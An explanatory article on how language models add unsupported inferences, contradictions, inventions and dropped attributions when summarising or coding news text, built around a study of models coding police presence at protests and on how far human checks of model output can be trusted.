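# Unsupported inference when language models read news text

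## What it means to say more than the article says

Large language models are programs that produce text after training on very large collections of writing. Newsrooms, researchers and ordinary readers use them to summarise news articles, answer questions about them and sort them into categories. In each case, the user gives the model a source text and expects the output to be based on it, but the output sometimes adds information that the source does not contain. For example, a model given a report of a demonstration may state that police attended because police usually attend demonstrations, even though the report never mentions them. This is an unsupported inference, a statement that the model derives from the source and an assumption about what is usual or likely, but presents as fact.

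A hallucination is any statement by a model that the source does not support. Unsupported inference is one kind, and pure invention is another. A source supports a statement if it contains the statement or if the statement follows from it without added assumptions. Most of the difficulty is in judging whether a statement follows.

### Entailed, contradicted or neither

Computational linguists study this question as natural language inference, in which they judge how a single statement relates to a text. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A text entails a statement that is definitely correct given the text, and contradicts one that is definitely incorrect. Every other statement is neutral. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper named Alex is asked at the checkout whether he has brought a bag. He curses himself for forgetting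 and says he needs to buy one. The text entails that Alex needs a bag and contradicts the statement that he remembered to bring one. The statement that the cashier is middle-aged is neutral, because the story neither establishes it nor rules it out.

Entailment usually draws on some knowledge from outside the text. *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), which gives the annotation rules for a competition run by the US standards agency NIST, allows this as long as the outside knowledge does not establish the conclusion on its own. Under those rules, a sentence about the second flight of the Airbus A380 entails that the aircraft had already made a first one. A statement that a trial "is expected to start on December 16" does not entail that the defendant went to court on that day, even if other articles confirm it, because trial dates often change.

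The same rules use a fairly loose definition of entailment: "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true", where T is the text and H the statement. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) argue that this is too weak. In their counterexample, John enters a raffle with a million tickets. Any reader would judge that he most probably lost, yet the text leaves open who won. They therefore require that a typical reader be justified in inferring H itself, not just that H is most likely true. Similarly, a coder could accept the presence of police at a demonstration as entailed under the looser wording, but not under Korman and colleagues' definition.

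Their stricter definition still admits common knowledge. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails that there are Algerians in France, at least for readers who know where Paris is. They define entailment relative to a group of readers because such knowledge varies: most New Zealanders, but few other people, would know that a man "from Tauranga" is from New Zealand. Unlike the location of Paris, the habit of sending police to demonstrations has exceptions. To test an inference, a reader can write down the premise it needs and ask whether the statement could still be false even if the source is accurate and the premise holds as a general rule. If so, the inference is unsupported.

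The test still leaves some hard cases. Havaldar and colleagues count it as entailed that Alex's grocery store gives out no free bags, though a stricter reader might object that the store could have run out. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, a 2022 analysis of how annotators label such pairs, found that people tend to accept a statement as entailed when it adds only a little to the text. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues took 225 pairs that earlier annotators had labelled neutral and showed each to five people. The majority label changed to entailment for 31 pairs, and all five people agreed on only 105. Any count of unsupported statements is subject to some disagreement of this kind, even when researchers agree on how strict the definition should be.

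### Faithful and true

A statement is faithful if it agrees with the source, even when the source is wrong, and factual if it agrees with the world, even when the source doesn't mention the matter. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a passage in which water has a smell. A model that summarises the passage with "water is odorless" has written something true but unfaithful.

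A summary can be unfaithful even when what it adds is true and contradicts nothing in the source. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton, 2024) describes a conversation in which a speaker plans to vote for "Biden" and a summary that says "Joe Biden". The first name is correct, but the model added it from outside the conversation.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) states the difference formally. For a reference text R and any claim c in a model's answer, R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c.

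- The answer is unfaithful if it contains at least one claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
- The answer is factually incorrect if it contains at least one claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c holds, or at least one specific, checkable claim that is false.

Adding an unsupported detail to a correct answer makes it unfaithful, and also inaccurate if the detail is false. Valjakka and colleagues work with quiz questions and short reference answers, where it would be odd to penalise a true detail, but they accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries. In news, an inference that the article doesn't support remains unsupported even if it turns out to be right. Other coverage may confirm that police attended the demonstration, but it cannot show that the model took that fact from the article it was given.

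### Four kinds of error

A contradiction conflicts with something in the source, as when the article reports two people injured and the summary reports five. A pure invention doesn't conflict with the source but has no starting point in it either, as when a model makes up a quotation.

An unsupported inference starts from something in the text. Ramprasad and colleagues use the term "circumstantial inference" for one version, in which a model draws a conclusion from circumstantial but not direct evidence. In their leading example, Greg tells Betsy that he must stay late at work, and the two argue over who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son". He may well be, but neither speaker says so, and he could also be a nephew or a stepson. Unlike an invention, this guess can be traced to particular lines in the conversation, and the error is hard to notice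 because those lines look like evidence.

Attribution loss turns what a named person said into a plain statement of fact. An article that reads "police said the crowd threw stones" entails that the police said so, but not that the crowd threw stones. The term comes from *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025), which asked three AI tools about documents on the US dispute over TikTok. A senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026) calls the same error "claim laundering". *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) uses "factwashing" more broadly, for rewrites that keep a claim but drop who made it, how sure they were or when it held.

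Some evidence suggests that models give little weight to the difference between a reported claim and a fact. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measured how far models' probability estimates moved when they were given new information. Introducing the information with "Someone said that", instead of as something learned, reduced the movement by only about 5% to 25% in seven of the setups tested. The experiment measured probability estimates, not summaries, so it is only indirect evidence about attribution loss.

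Contradictions are the easiest of these errors to catch because the article contains the evidence against them. A check that looks only for contradictions will miss invented details, unsupported inferences and dropped attributions.

### A constructed example

The following news item is invented for illustration, as are the town and the people in it.

> About 300 people marched through the centre of Eastbrook on Saturday to protest against the planned closure of the town's only hospital. The march ended outside the town hall, where protesters blocked the main road for two hours. Ruth Dahl, who organised the protest, said the council had ignored a petition with 9,000 signatures. Dahl's group plans a second march for next Saturday.

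Suppose that a model, asked about this item, produces the six statements below.

| Statement | Relation to the source | Assumption it needs | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The march took place at a weekend. | Entailed | Saturday is part of the weekend | Supported (sound inference) |
| Police attended the march. | Neither | Police usually attend marches that block main roads | Unsupported inference (likely) |
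| A second march took place a week later. | Neither | Marches usually go ahead as planned | Unsupported inference |
| The council ignored a petition with 9,000 signatures. | Neither | Dahl's account is correct | Attribution loss |
| The protesters blocked the road for only half an hour. | Contradicted | None | Contradiction |
| A brass band led the march. | Neither | None that the item suggests | Pure invention |

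The statement that police attended is the most tempting, since they are more likely to be present when a road is blocked for two hours than at a quiet vigil. It is still a guess, because the item lacks the few words, such as "officers diverted traffic", that would entail it. The opposite statement, that no police attended, has no better support, because a four-sentence report leaves out most of what happened and may not mention police who were there.

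### Codebooks, rationales and abstention

Social scientists who want to count such things across thousands of articles write a codebook, a set of rules that human or machine coders use to sort texts into categories. For the Eastbrook item, coders might enter 1 if the article reports police at the event, 0 if it reports that none came, and 9 if it does not mention them. The correct entry is 9, which is a form of abstention, meaning an answer that the source does not say.

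Researchers often also ask a model for a rationale, meaning its written reasons for the answer. A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Neither is guaranteed to show how the model reached its result, but both can reveal an assumption that the code alone does not show. For instance, a model may enter 1 and explain that police normally attend such marches.

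People can also choose the same label for different reasons. Riedler and colleagues had the same annotators judge each statement twice, once against a caption and once against the photograph it described. In 157 of the 850 pairs of explanations that the researchers classified, the annotator kept the same label but changed the reason for it.

Scoring rules differ in how they treat expressed doubt. The annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, recorded a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, and as an ordinary error if the model hesitated or wrote "I don't know". A model that hedges often can therefore have a low hallucination rate even if many of its answers are wrong.

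### What a hallucination rate counts

A hallucination rate is the share of units that contain a hallucination, so it means little unless you know the unit. Suppose a model writes ten summaries of five sentences each, with two claims in every sentence, for a total of 50 sentences and 100 claims. Checkers find six unsupported claims, spread across five sentences in three summaries. The hallucination rate is 30% per summary, 10% per sentence and 6% per claim.

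In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested systems that search a body of law and pass what they find to a language model. On questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, the best system used GPT-5 and averaged about 18 claims per answer. Its hallucination rate was 1.5% per claim but 20.1% per answer. Counting only claims that the evidence contradicted, and not those it merely failed to support, lowered the rates to 0.9% per claim and 10.7% per answer.

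The gap arises because each answer contains many claims. If each claim has a probability p of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.015 and n = 18, this is about 24%. The observed figure is a little lower, partly because unsupported claims cluster in the same answers. Half of the 30 faulty answers contained more than one.

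Because length matters so much, the choice of unit can change which system looks better. In the same test, a system built on GPT-4 had a lower rate per claim (2.9%) than one built on Mixtral, an older open model (4.7%), but a higher rate per answer (30.9% against 21.5%). The GPT-4 system averaged 13.5 claims per answer and the Mixtral system 6, so each GPT-4 answer had more than twice as many chances to contain an error.

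Abstention also affects the two rates differently. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tests whether models that write code refer to software packages that do not exist. A refusal contains no package names, so it leaves the rate per mention unchanged and lowers the rate per response. GPT-5.4-mini on its lowest reasoning setting declined or returned no usable code in 31.5% of cases, enough to make its rate per response look considerably better.

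### Why news is a demanding test

How much an unsupported inference matters depends on how the model is used. Ramprasad and colleagues point out that guessing at a family relationship in a casual chat does little harm, while inferring that a patient has diabetes from talk of blood sugar could do a good deal of harm. News is one of the more demanding uses. Park and colleagues chose it for their tests because the original article is available for comparison and because news reports state who did what to whom, so a small change can shift blame.

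Journalists need to know who made each claim to judge whether to trust it, and they can't do that if a tool leaves out the speaker. Readers of a summary usually have no reason to open the original, so they can't tell a reported detail from a probable one. The damage is harder to see for researchers who code articles into data, because a plausible guess looks the same in a spreadsheet as a reported fact. If a model records police at every march where they would be expected, the data will show police at nearly all marches, and anyone who uses it to study when police stay away will be measuring the model's assumption.

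## Rationales checked by hand: were police at the event?

Researchers who turn news reports of protests into data often need to know whether police were there. In *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, Lin and Zhang (2025), sociologists at Stony Brook University, put this question to two language models and checked the models' reasons against the articles. They wanted to know when social scientists can trust a model to code text in place of a person. They posted the paper in March 2025, and the journal version, *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025), appeared online in *Social Science Computer Review* that August. The journal abstract describes the same kind of evaluation but gives no model names or counts. The detailed figures come from the March version.

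### The articles and the coding tasks

The human answers came from the Dynamics of Collective Action database, whose coders read *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 1995 and recorded more than 20,000 protest events. For each event they noted who protested, what the protesters demanded, which tactics they used and whether police attended, made arrests or used force. The database does not include the articles, so Lin and Zhang matched its records to a separate archive of full *Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. The two sources overlap from 1987 to 1995. Lin and Zhang do not report how many articles matched.

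The models coded police presence as yes or no. They sorted the size of the protest into six bands, from 1–9 people to 10,000 or more, and picked up to four protest activities from a list that included petitions, sit-ins and looting. An answer on activities counted as correct if it included every activity the human coders had listed. Adding an activity that the article never mentioned did not lower a model's score, so this score cannot detect unsupported inference.

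All the prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no worked examples. One version asked only for a number. Another added "Let us think step by step" and asked for reasons. The last told the model to imagine three experts who write down their thinking one step at a time and leave if they notice a mistake. In the step-by-step prompt that Lin and Zhang print, the number comes before the reasoning, so what they call a chain of thought is a rationale for an answer the model has already given.

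In the one police prompt that the paper prints in full, the model must determine whether the article "mentions police at the event". The only codes are 1 for yes and 0 for no, so an article that doesn't mention police should be coded 0. A model can therefore answer correctly without inferring whether police were actually there.

### How well the labels matched the database

Lin and Zhang tested GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, with all three prompts. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, they report results only for the step-by-step prompt.

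| Task and score | GPT-4, number only | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-4, three experts | Llama 3 8B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police presence, accuracy | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Police presence, F1 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Protest size, accuracy | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Protest size, F1 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Activities, all listed ones found | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

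Accuracy, the share of articles on which the model and the database agree, can look high when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Protesting the Police*, Reynolds-Stenson (2017) used 7,463 New York State events from the same database and found that police were reported at about a quarter of them. If the share was similar in Lin and Zhang's articles, a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 75% of the time, almost as often as Llama.

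F1 corrects for this by combining the share of the model's "yes" answers that the database confirms with the share of the database's "yes" cases that the model finds. The program that always answers "no" would have an F1 of zero.

Taken together, the two scores also indicate the direction in which each model erred. Let A be the accuracy, F the F1 score and T the share of articles that both the model and the database code as "yes". If F1 refers to the "yes" cases, as it usually does in a yes/no task, then T = F(1 − A) / 2(1 − F). Lin and Zhang do not publish a breakdown of the errors, but this formula gives an approximate one for the step-by-step prompt once the share of police cases is known. With a share of 25%, it looks like this:

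| Articles out of 100 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Both model and database "yes" | 13 | 16 |
| Only the model "yes" | 3 | 14 |
| Only the database "yes" | 12 | 9 |
| Both "no" | 72 | 61 |

The entries depend on the assumed share, but the gap between the models does not. If both models coded the same articles, Llama gave about 11 more unconfirmed "yes" answers per 100 articles than GPT-4 and missed slightly fewer cases where police were present. Llama's lower accuracy comes entirely from answering "yes" too often. Not every such answer is an unsupported inference, since the database may be wrong or the model may have misread a sentence, but a model that assumes police were present would produce this pattern.

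### Three inferences that went too far

To see how the models reached their answers, Lin and Zhang selected 100 articles and had both models code police presence with step-by-step reasoning. They then checked the reasoning for factual errors by hand, comparing what each model had drawn from the article with the article itself. They judged all 100 of GPT-4's rationales correct. They found errors in Llama's and printed three as examples. In all three, Llama answered "yes" although the article does not mention police at the event.

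One article describes David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, taking the oath of office as a member of the Louisiana legislature. Llama's rationale starts soundly by placing the ceremony in the House chamber, inferring that this was probably in the State Capitol or another government building, and noting that other lawmakers were there and reacted. It then adds that police "would likely be present at such an event", given the controversy over Duke, and concludes that they "were indeed present". This assumes that police attend controversial events in government buildings. Even if that is generally true, it supports only the word "likely", which Llama dropped in its conclusion. Llama also addressed what probably happened, whereas the printed prompt is about what the article mentions.

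The error about recruiting is odder. Llama wrote that the article mentions police only once, and quoted a sentence about departments that must explain a failure and submit to an outside review of their recruiting. That sentence does not contain the word "police". Llama presumably interpreted the departments as police departments, which the rest of the article may well support. It then used the sentence as a hint that police were at the event, while adding that the sentence does not explicitly state their presence. This inference assumes that any article mentioning police is reporting police at the event. It confuses the subject of an article with the people at the scene, more than it relies on a belief about protests. The rationale supports the answer "no", but Llama had already written "yes".

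In the remaining example, student editors protested against a university rule by handing out their publications across campus, and the university could disband their groups in response. Llama's conclusion was that there "may be some interaction or presence of police". This assumes at least that the university would act against the editors during the protest and that it would use police to do so. Llama's summary of the article supports neither assumption, and a university can disband student groups by letter.

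All three rationales contain a hedge ("would likely", "might", "may"), but the code that goes into the dataset is a plain 1.

The general belief behind two of the errors, that police turn up when there is trouble, is also a poor guide to what newspapers report. Earl, Soule and McCarthy found in *Protest under fire* that police did not attend most protest events in New York State between 1968 and 1973, a period with a reputation for heavy-handed policing. Reynolds-Stenson estimated a 7% chance of police presence at a protest of average size with none of the special features in the statistical model, such as violence or counterdemonstrators. Confrontational tactics raised the chance to 30%, so a coder who assumed that police were present at such a protest would still be wrong more often than right. These figures come from newspaper reports and may miss police whom the reporter left out, but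 the coding task covers only what the reporter included.

Errors like the one about recruiting could also distort research findings. Reynolds-Stenson found that the estimated chance of police presence was nearly twice as high at protests about police brutality (13%) as at other protests (7%). Articles about police brutality protests will mention police because the protests are about them. A model that treated any mention of police as evidence of their presence would produce a similar association even if police were no more likely to be at these protests than at others.

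### What zero errors in 100 can establish

GPT-4's perfect result does not mean that its error rate is zero. As with the claims in an answer, if each rationale independently has a probability π of containing an error, n rationales are all correct with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this equal to α, the accepted risk of being wrong, and solve for the highest rate that is still compatible with the result:

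π = 1 − α^(1/n)

If a check of 100 rationales finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 2.95% at α = 0.05. Across 10,000 articles, GPT-4 could produce up to about 295 faulty rationales and still have at least a 5% chance of passing this check. To bring the limit below 1%, Lin and Zhang would have needed to check 299 rationales and find no errors.

The upper limit is somewhat higher for the error that matters most here, which is stating that police were present when the article does not report them. If about 25 of the 100 articles did report police, GPT-4 could have made this error on only about 75, which raises the limit to 3.9%.

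The calculation also assumes that the sample was random and that the checkers caught every error. Lin and Zhang write only that they "selected" the articles. They do not report how many people checked each rationale, or whether the checkers knew which model had written it. Medical researchers often approximate the same limit as 3/n, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Checkers might miss errors because people tend to accept fluent explanations, for example. If they caught only half of the faulty rationales, the limit would double from 2.95% to 5.9%.

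### Correct rationales and wrong labels

GPT-4's labels disagreed with the database on about 15% of articles, yet none of its rationales failed the hand check of 100 articles. If those 100 were a random sample, about 15 should have had labels that disagreed with the database, and the probability that none did is less than one in ten million. So some of the rationales that passed were almost certainly given for answers that the database contradicts.

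Part of the explanation may be that the hand check looked for false statements, not omissions. If an article mentions arrests in its final paragraph and GPT-4 overlooks them, the rationale can describe the rest of the article accurately and still end in the wrong answer. The estimated breakdown fits this explanation. With police reported in a quarter of the articles, most of GPT-4's disagreements are cases it missed, but with a share of 20%, missed cases and extra ones would be about equally common.

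Another difference is that the human coders recorded individual events, whereas the models received whole articles. In *LLVMs4Protest*, an earlier project that matched *Times* articles to the same database, Zhang (2023) found the text of 16,700 articles and dropped those that covered several protests, which left 11,902. Nearly three in ten articles therefore described more than one event. If police attended one of two marches in an article, a model that answers "yes" for the article will disagree with the database record for the other march. Lin and Zhang do not mention whether they removed such articles.

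Unclear definitions could explain some of the other disagreements. The printed prompt does not specify whether campus guards count as police, or whether a police chief who comments the next day was "at the event". The database also contains errors. Its coders reached reliability scores above 90%, which is high, but a few of the 15 disagreements per 100 articles could still be human mistakes.

If the database is wrong, GPT-4 is better than its score suggests. If GPT-4 overlooked mentions of police in the text, it has a weakness, but a different one from unsupported inference. Finding out which is true would require rereading the disputed articles, which Lin and Zhang do not report doing.

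### Comparing GPT-4 with Llama

The study provides limited evidence of a difference between the two models. Lin and Zhang give three examples of Llama's errors but no total, so its error rate is unknown. Three errors would not be enough to establish a difference. If the models were equally prone to error and exactly three articles caused an error in one model but not the other, all three errors would come from the same model a quarter of the time by chance. With six such articles, the probability drops to about 3%. The label scores are better evidence that Llama answered "yes" too readily because they cover more articles, but they do not show why.

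Even if the difference were proven, it would be hard to explain. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, though few doubt that it is much larger. Lin and Zhang also ran Llama in a 4-bit version, which stores each parameter with less precision so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. The errors could stem from Llama's size, its compression or its training. Running the same model with and without compression, and then a larger model from the same family, would help separate these causes. Lin and Zhang note that Meta had already released a much larger and stronger model, Llama 3.1 405B, which they did not test.

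OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so the study is more useful for showing what the error looks like than for estimating how often current models make it.

### Why repeated runs and probabilities miss a habit

Lin and Zhang also tested whether GPT-4 gives stable answers by running the same prompt 25 times on each of 200 randomly drawn articles. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in the codes that comes from differences between articles rather than between runs. It was 0.934 for police presence, which counts as excellent, and 0.518 for protest size, which counts as moderate.

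The intraclass correlation measures whether the runs agree with each other, not whether they agree with the article. For example, a model might correctly code the 50 of 200 articles that report police, but also answer "yes" for 20 articles about tense events that don't mention police. If it gives the same answers in every run, the intraclass correlation is a perfect 1, although 20 of its 70 "yes" codes are unsupported. Repetition exposes only errors that vary from run to run, so it can't reveal a fixed assumption about when police attend.

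Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters on quiz questions. They called an error self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in its standard response and in 15 further random samples. They scored several detection methods by the probability that the method rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, a method based on disagreement between samples scored 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. The models answered from memory, not from an article, so the exact figures may not carry over to news coding.

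Lin and Zhang also suggested checking token probabilities, which measure how strongly the model favoured the "1" or "0" it produced. GPT-4's probability was above 95% for most articles, and they recommend that researchers review the rest, which numbered 137 in their test. This is a sensible way to find borderline cases, but a model that firmly associates controversy with police may produce an unsupported "1" with a probability of 99%, which the review would miss. In Tan and colleagues' test on science questions, the score for token probabilities fell from 0.82 on varying errors to 0.63 on self-consistent ones.

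Asking for reasoning before the answer can make the probabilities even less informative. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice science questions to Llama 3.1 8B with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%, but token probabilities became worse at separating wrong answers from right ones, scoring 0.77 instead of 0.86 on the same scale. The model was also more confident in its remaining mistakes. Lin and Zhang's probability test avoided this problem because its prompt asked only for a number, but it therefore produced no rationale in which a reader could have spotted the assumption.

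## How far hand checks can be trusted

A hand check, such as Lin and Zhang's review of 100 rationales, measures the model against a person's judgment. Several recent projects have relied on such checks or tested how people behave when making them.

### A review of 514 newspaper articles

In *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets*, Anderson, Benítez and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to build a dataset of violent events in Colombia's armed conflict. They started with scans of 235,000 newspaper articles published between 1992 and 2022. Software converted each scan to text, and the model then answered 32 questions about it, such as where the violence happened and who the attackers were. To measure accuracy, the researchers reviewed 514 randomly selected articles by hand.

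| Question | Correct | When the model made errors |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 98.6% | The article mentioned several places |
| Attacker group | 96.0% | The attacker's identity was ambiguous |
| Any violence | 90.2% | Not reported |
| Number of victims | 89.7% | The article mentioned several groups or types of victims |
| Type of violence | 86.6% | Not reported |
| Type of victim | 84.6% | Not reported |

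The review sorts errors by question rather than by cause, so it does not show how many were unsupported inferences. One of the 53 errors in the number of victims involved an article that reported 14 deaths and 23 injuries. The model answered 14, which omits the injured but is not an unsupported inference. Errors about attackers are more relevant because a model that reads about an unclaimed attack might name the armed group that usually operates in the area. Anderson and colleagues found 18 errors about attackers, but they count wrongly named groups together with groups the model missed.

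In four of the 514 articles, the conversion had produced unreadable text, and the model answered the questions anyway. It had almost nothing to reason from, so its answers were closer to invention than to inference. At a rate of four in 514 (0.8%), a dataset of 100,000 articles would contain nearly 800 such records. A check of 100 articles would have had about a 46% chance of missing the problem. The researchers then excluded texts of fewer than 500 characters, which consistently had this problem. That keeps most of the bad records out of the data, but the model could still invent answers for a longer text that is just as garbled.

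The paper's report of the review is incomplete. For the attacker question, it reports 489 correct answers and 18 errors, which leaves seven articles unaccounted for. It also doesn't state how many people did the checking, how often they agreed or whether they saw the model's answers first.

### Checking only the positive answers

If a model infers police presence without evidence, its errors will be among its "yes" answers, so checking a sample of those is more efficient than checking a random sample of all articles. In the estimated breakdown of Lin and Zhang's results, GPT-4 answered "yes" for about 16 articles in 100. A checker would therefore need about 375 random articles to find 60 "yes" answers.

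Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) took this direct approach in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*. They used 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, an organisation that supports open-source software, discussed whether projects had succeeded after a trial period. GPT-4o decided whether each email met the definition of each of six codes, such as whether it commented on the work of the project's mentors. On a test set of 120 emails that two experts had coded, the model's F1 scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. But on the full collection, it applied several codes more often than expected from the test. One researcher then audited 60 random positive answers for each code.

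The share of wrong answers ranged from 8% for the code on corporate involvement to 53% for the code on mentors. In the earlier test, only 22% of the positive answers on mentors were wrong, but that figure came from about nine emails. A code can score well on a test with few positive cases and still have a high error rate.

The auditor had to judge whether each answer was valid by comparing the passage with the code's definition. The auditor used the model's rationale only to find the relevant lines and, if the answer was wrong, to classify the error. The same rule could have caught wrong labels with accurate rationales in Lin and Zhang's check. But the auditor still read the rationales, and Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled some judgments towards the model's answer. If it did, the true error rates are higher than the reported ones.

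They sorted the errors into two classes, and some answers fell into both:

- Misinterpretation: the answer breaks the code's definition, often by ignoring an explicit exclusion. This affected 52% of the audited answers on mentors.
- Meta-discussion: the email debates a criterion but does not apply it to the project. An email might ask whether a rule really exists, for example, without commenting on whether the project follows it. This affected 17% of the answers on policy compliance.

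Meta-discussion resembles Llama's error about police recruiting, in which the model confused the subject of an article with the people at the scene. Misinterpretation is broader but can include unsupported inference. Under the mentor code's definition, the model should not assume that a named person is a mentor unless this is explicit in the email. The paper does not report how many errors broke that rule.

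Dunivin and colleagues then used the two classes to write instructions for a second pass. For the four codes with the most errors, GPT-4o reread each email it had marked as positive, together with the definition and its original rationale. It was to reject the answer only if none of the reasons given held up. On the 60 audited answers about mentors, the published rates imply the following result:

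| Human judgment | Second pass keeps the answer | Second pass rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid (28) | 21 | 7 |
| Wrong (32) | 5 | 27 |

The share of wrong answers among those kept fell from 53% to 19%, but a quarter of the valid answers were also discarded. On a new random sample of 150 emails, estimated F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for mentors and from 0.52 to 0.69 for technical and market relevance. It rose by only 0.04 and 0.05 for the other two codes.

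These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same audited answers to identify the typical errors and to test the second pass. The estimates for the new sample also draw on those answers. The method also can't recover cases the model missed, because it rereads only positive answers.

### How the model's answer influences the checker

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that seeing a suggested answer influences checkers. It reports a preregistered experiment with 410 paid online annotators, whose main test used 200 quotations from community conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five people labelled each quotation with themes from a codebook, either unaided or with GPT-4's suggestions in view. A majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when working unaided, and 81% to 87% when they could see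 the suggestions, depending on how the screen displayed them.

Showing annotators GPT-4's labels also made the model look more accurate than it was. Its F1 was 0.47 when measured against the labels of unaided annotators, and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. Agreement among the annotators rose as well: all five confirmed 8% of GPT-4's labels when working unaided, but 38% when the labels were already highlighted on the screen. High agreement between checkers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if they have all seen the same model's answer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators who could see a model's sentiment and emotion labels agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers tried a blind round but went back to showing the labels, so their agreement figures may be too high for the same reason.

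A checker who has already formed a judgment can still be influenced. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 participants each read three short news excerpts and classified them as left, centre or right. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7, then saw a label and an explanation from GPT-4o and answered again. Half received a one-sentence explanation and half a longer one with three points. The researchers used a media-rating organisation's label for each publisher as the reference.

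Participants' average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75. The increase was almost the same whether the model's label matched the reference (0.46) or not (0.45). Their agreement with the model rose from 61% to 72%, but their agreement with the reference stayed at 47%, because they moved closer to the reference when the model matched it and equally far from it when the model didn't.

Participants changed 51 of their 372 answers. The published figures imply that 42 of these changes were to the model's label and only three were away from it. Those who saw the longer explanation changed 37 of 186 answers, compared with 14 of 186 for the shorter one. This difference matters for checks of rationales because rationales are often detailed, but it may not be due to length alone. Wang and colleagues generated the two kinds of explanation separately, and the model's label differed between them for eight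 of the 60 excerpts. They also had no group that read the excerpt twice without an explanation, so a second reading may account for some of the added confidence.

Both experiments used tasks that require interpretation. The effect may be weaker for more factual questions, such as whether an article mentions police. It is more likely to persist when the article only hints at the answer, because the checker then has to interpret the text.

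### What checkers overlook

People can also miss things without any influence from a model. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes how annotators labelled more than 10,000 texts for characteristics of the speaker, such as being vegetarian. An expert later reviewed a subset that focused on disagreements. More than 90% of the original annotators' positive labels were correct for eight of the nine characteristics, but the annotators had often found only about half of the cases that the expert accepted. They missed, for example, a speaker who complained that a dish didn't look vegetarian. They probably found a larger share of cases in the whole collection, because a subset chosen for disagreements contains more missed cases than usual.

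Annotators checking the same text may also find different errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same set of summaries. They marked similar numbers of errors, 176 and 154, but the passages they marked overlapped little, with a score of at most 0.34 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

A second checker reduces the number of missed errors. If two people each independently find half of the errors, together they find 75%. If they check 100 rationales and find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3.9%, compared with 5.9% for one checker alone.

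When two people check the same text independently, we can estimate how many errors both missed from their lists. If the first checker finds a errors, the second finds b, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is ab / m. For example, if they find 12 and 10 errors, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. They found 16 different errors, so both missed about four. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to notice, as plausible inferences tend to be.

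### When the human labels are unclear

Even a label that people assign independently can be a poor standard if it depends on conventions that the codebook leaves out. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, examined two published codebooks, one of which covers leaders' statements about European Union summits. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Tai and Li suggest that the original coders relied partly on unwritten conventions, which a model given the codebook would not have. Training may also have made those coders more careful.

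The other codebook classifies short news reports of political violence in Pakistan. It defines assassination as the deliberate targeting of a person, but a note applies the category to cases where "a body is found with bullet wounds" or other marks of violence. A coder who follows the note must infer from the wounds that someone deliberately targeted the victim, so the codebook itself requires an unsupported inference. Of the reports that the human coders had placed in the category "other", Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, coded 30% as assassinations.

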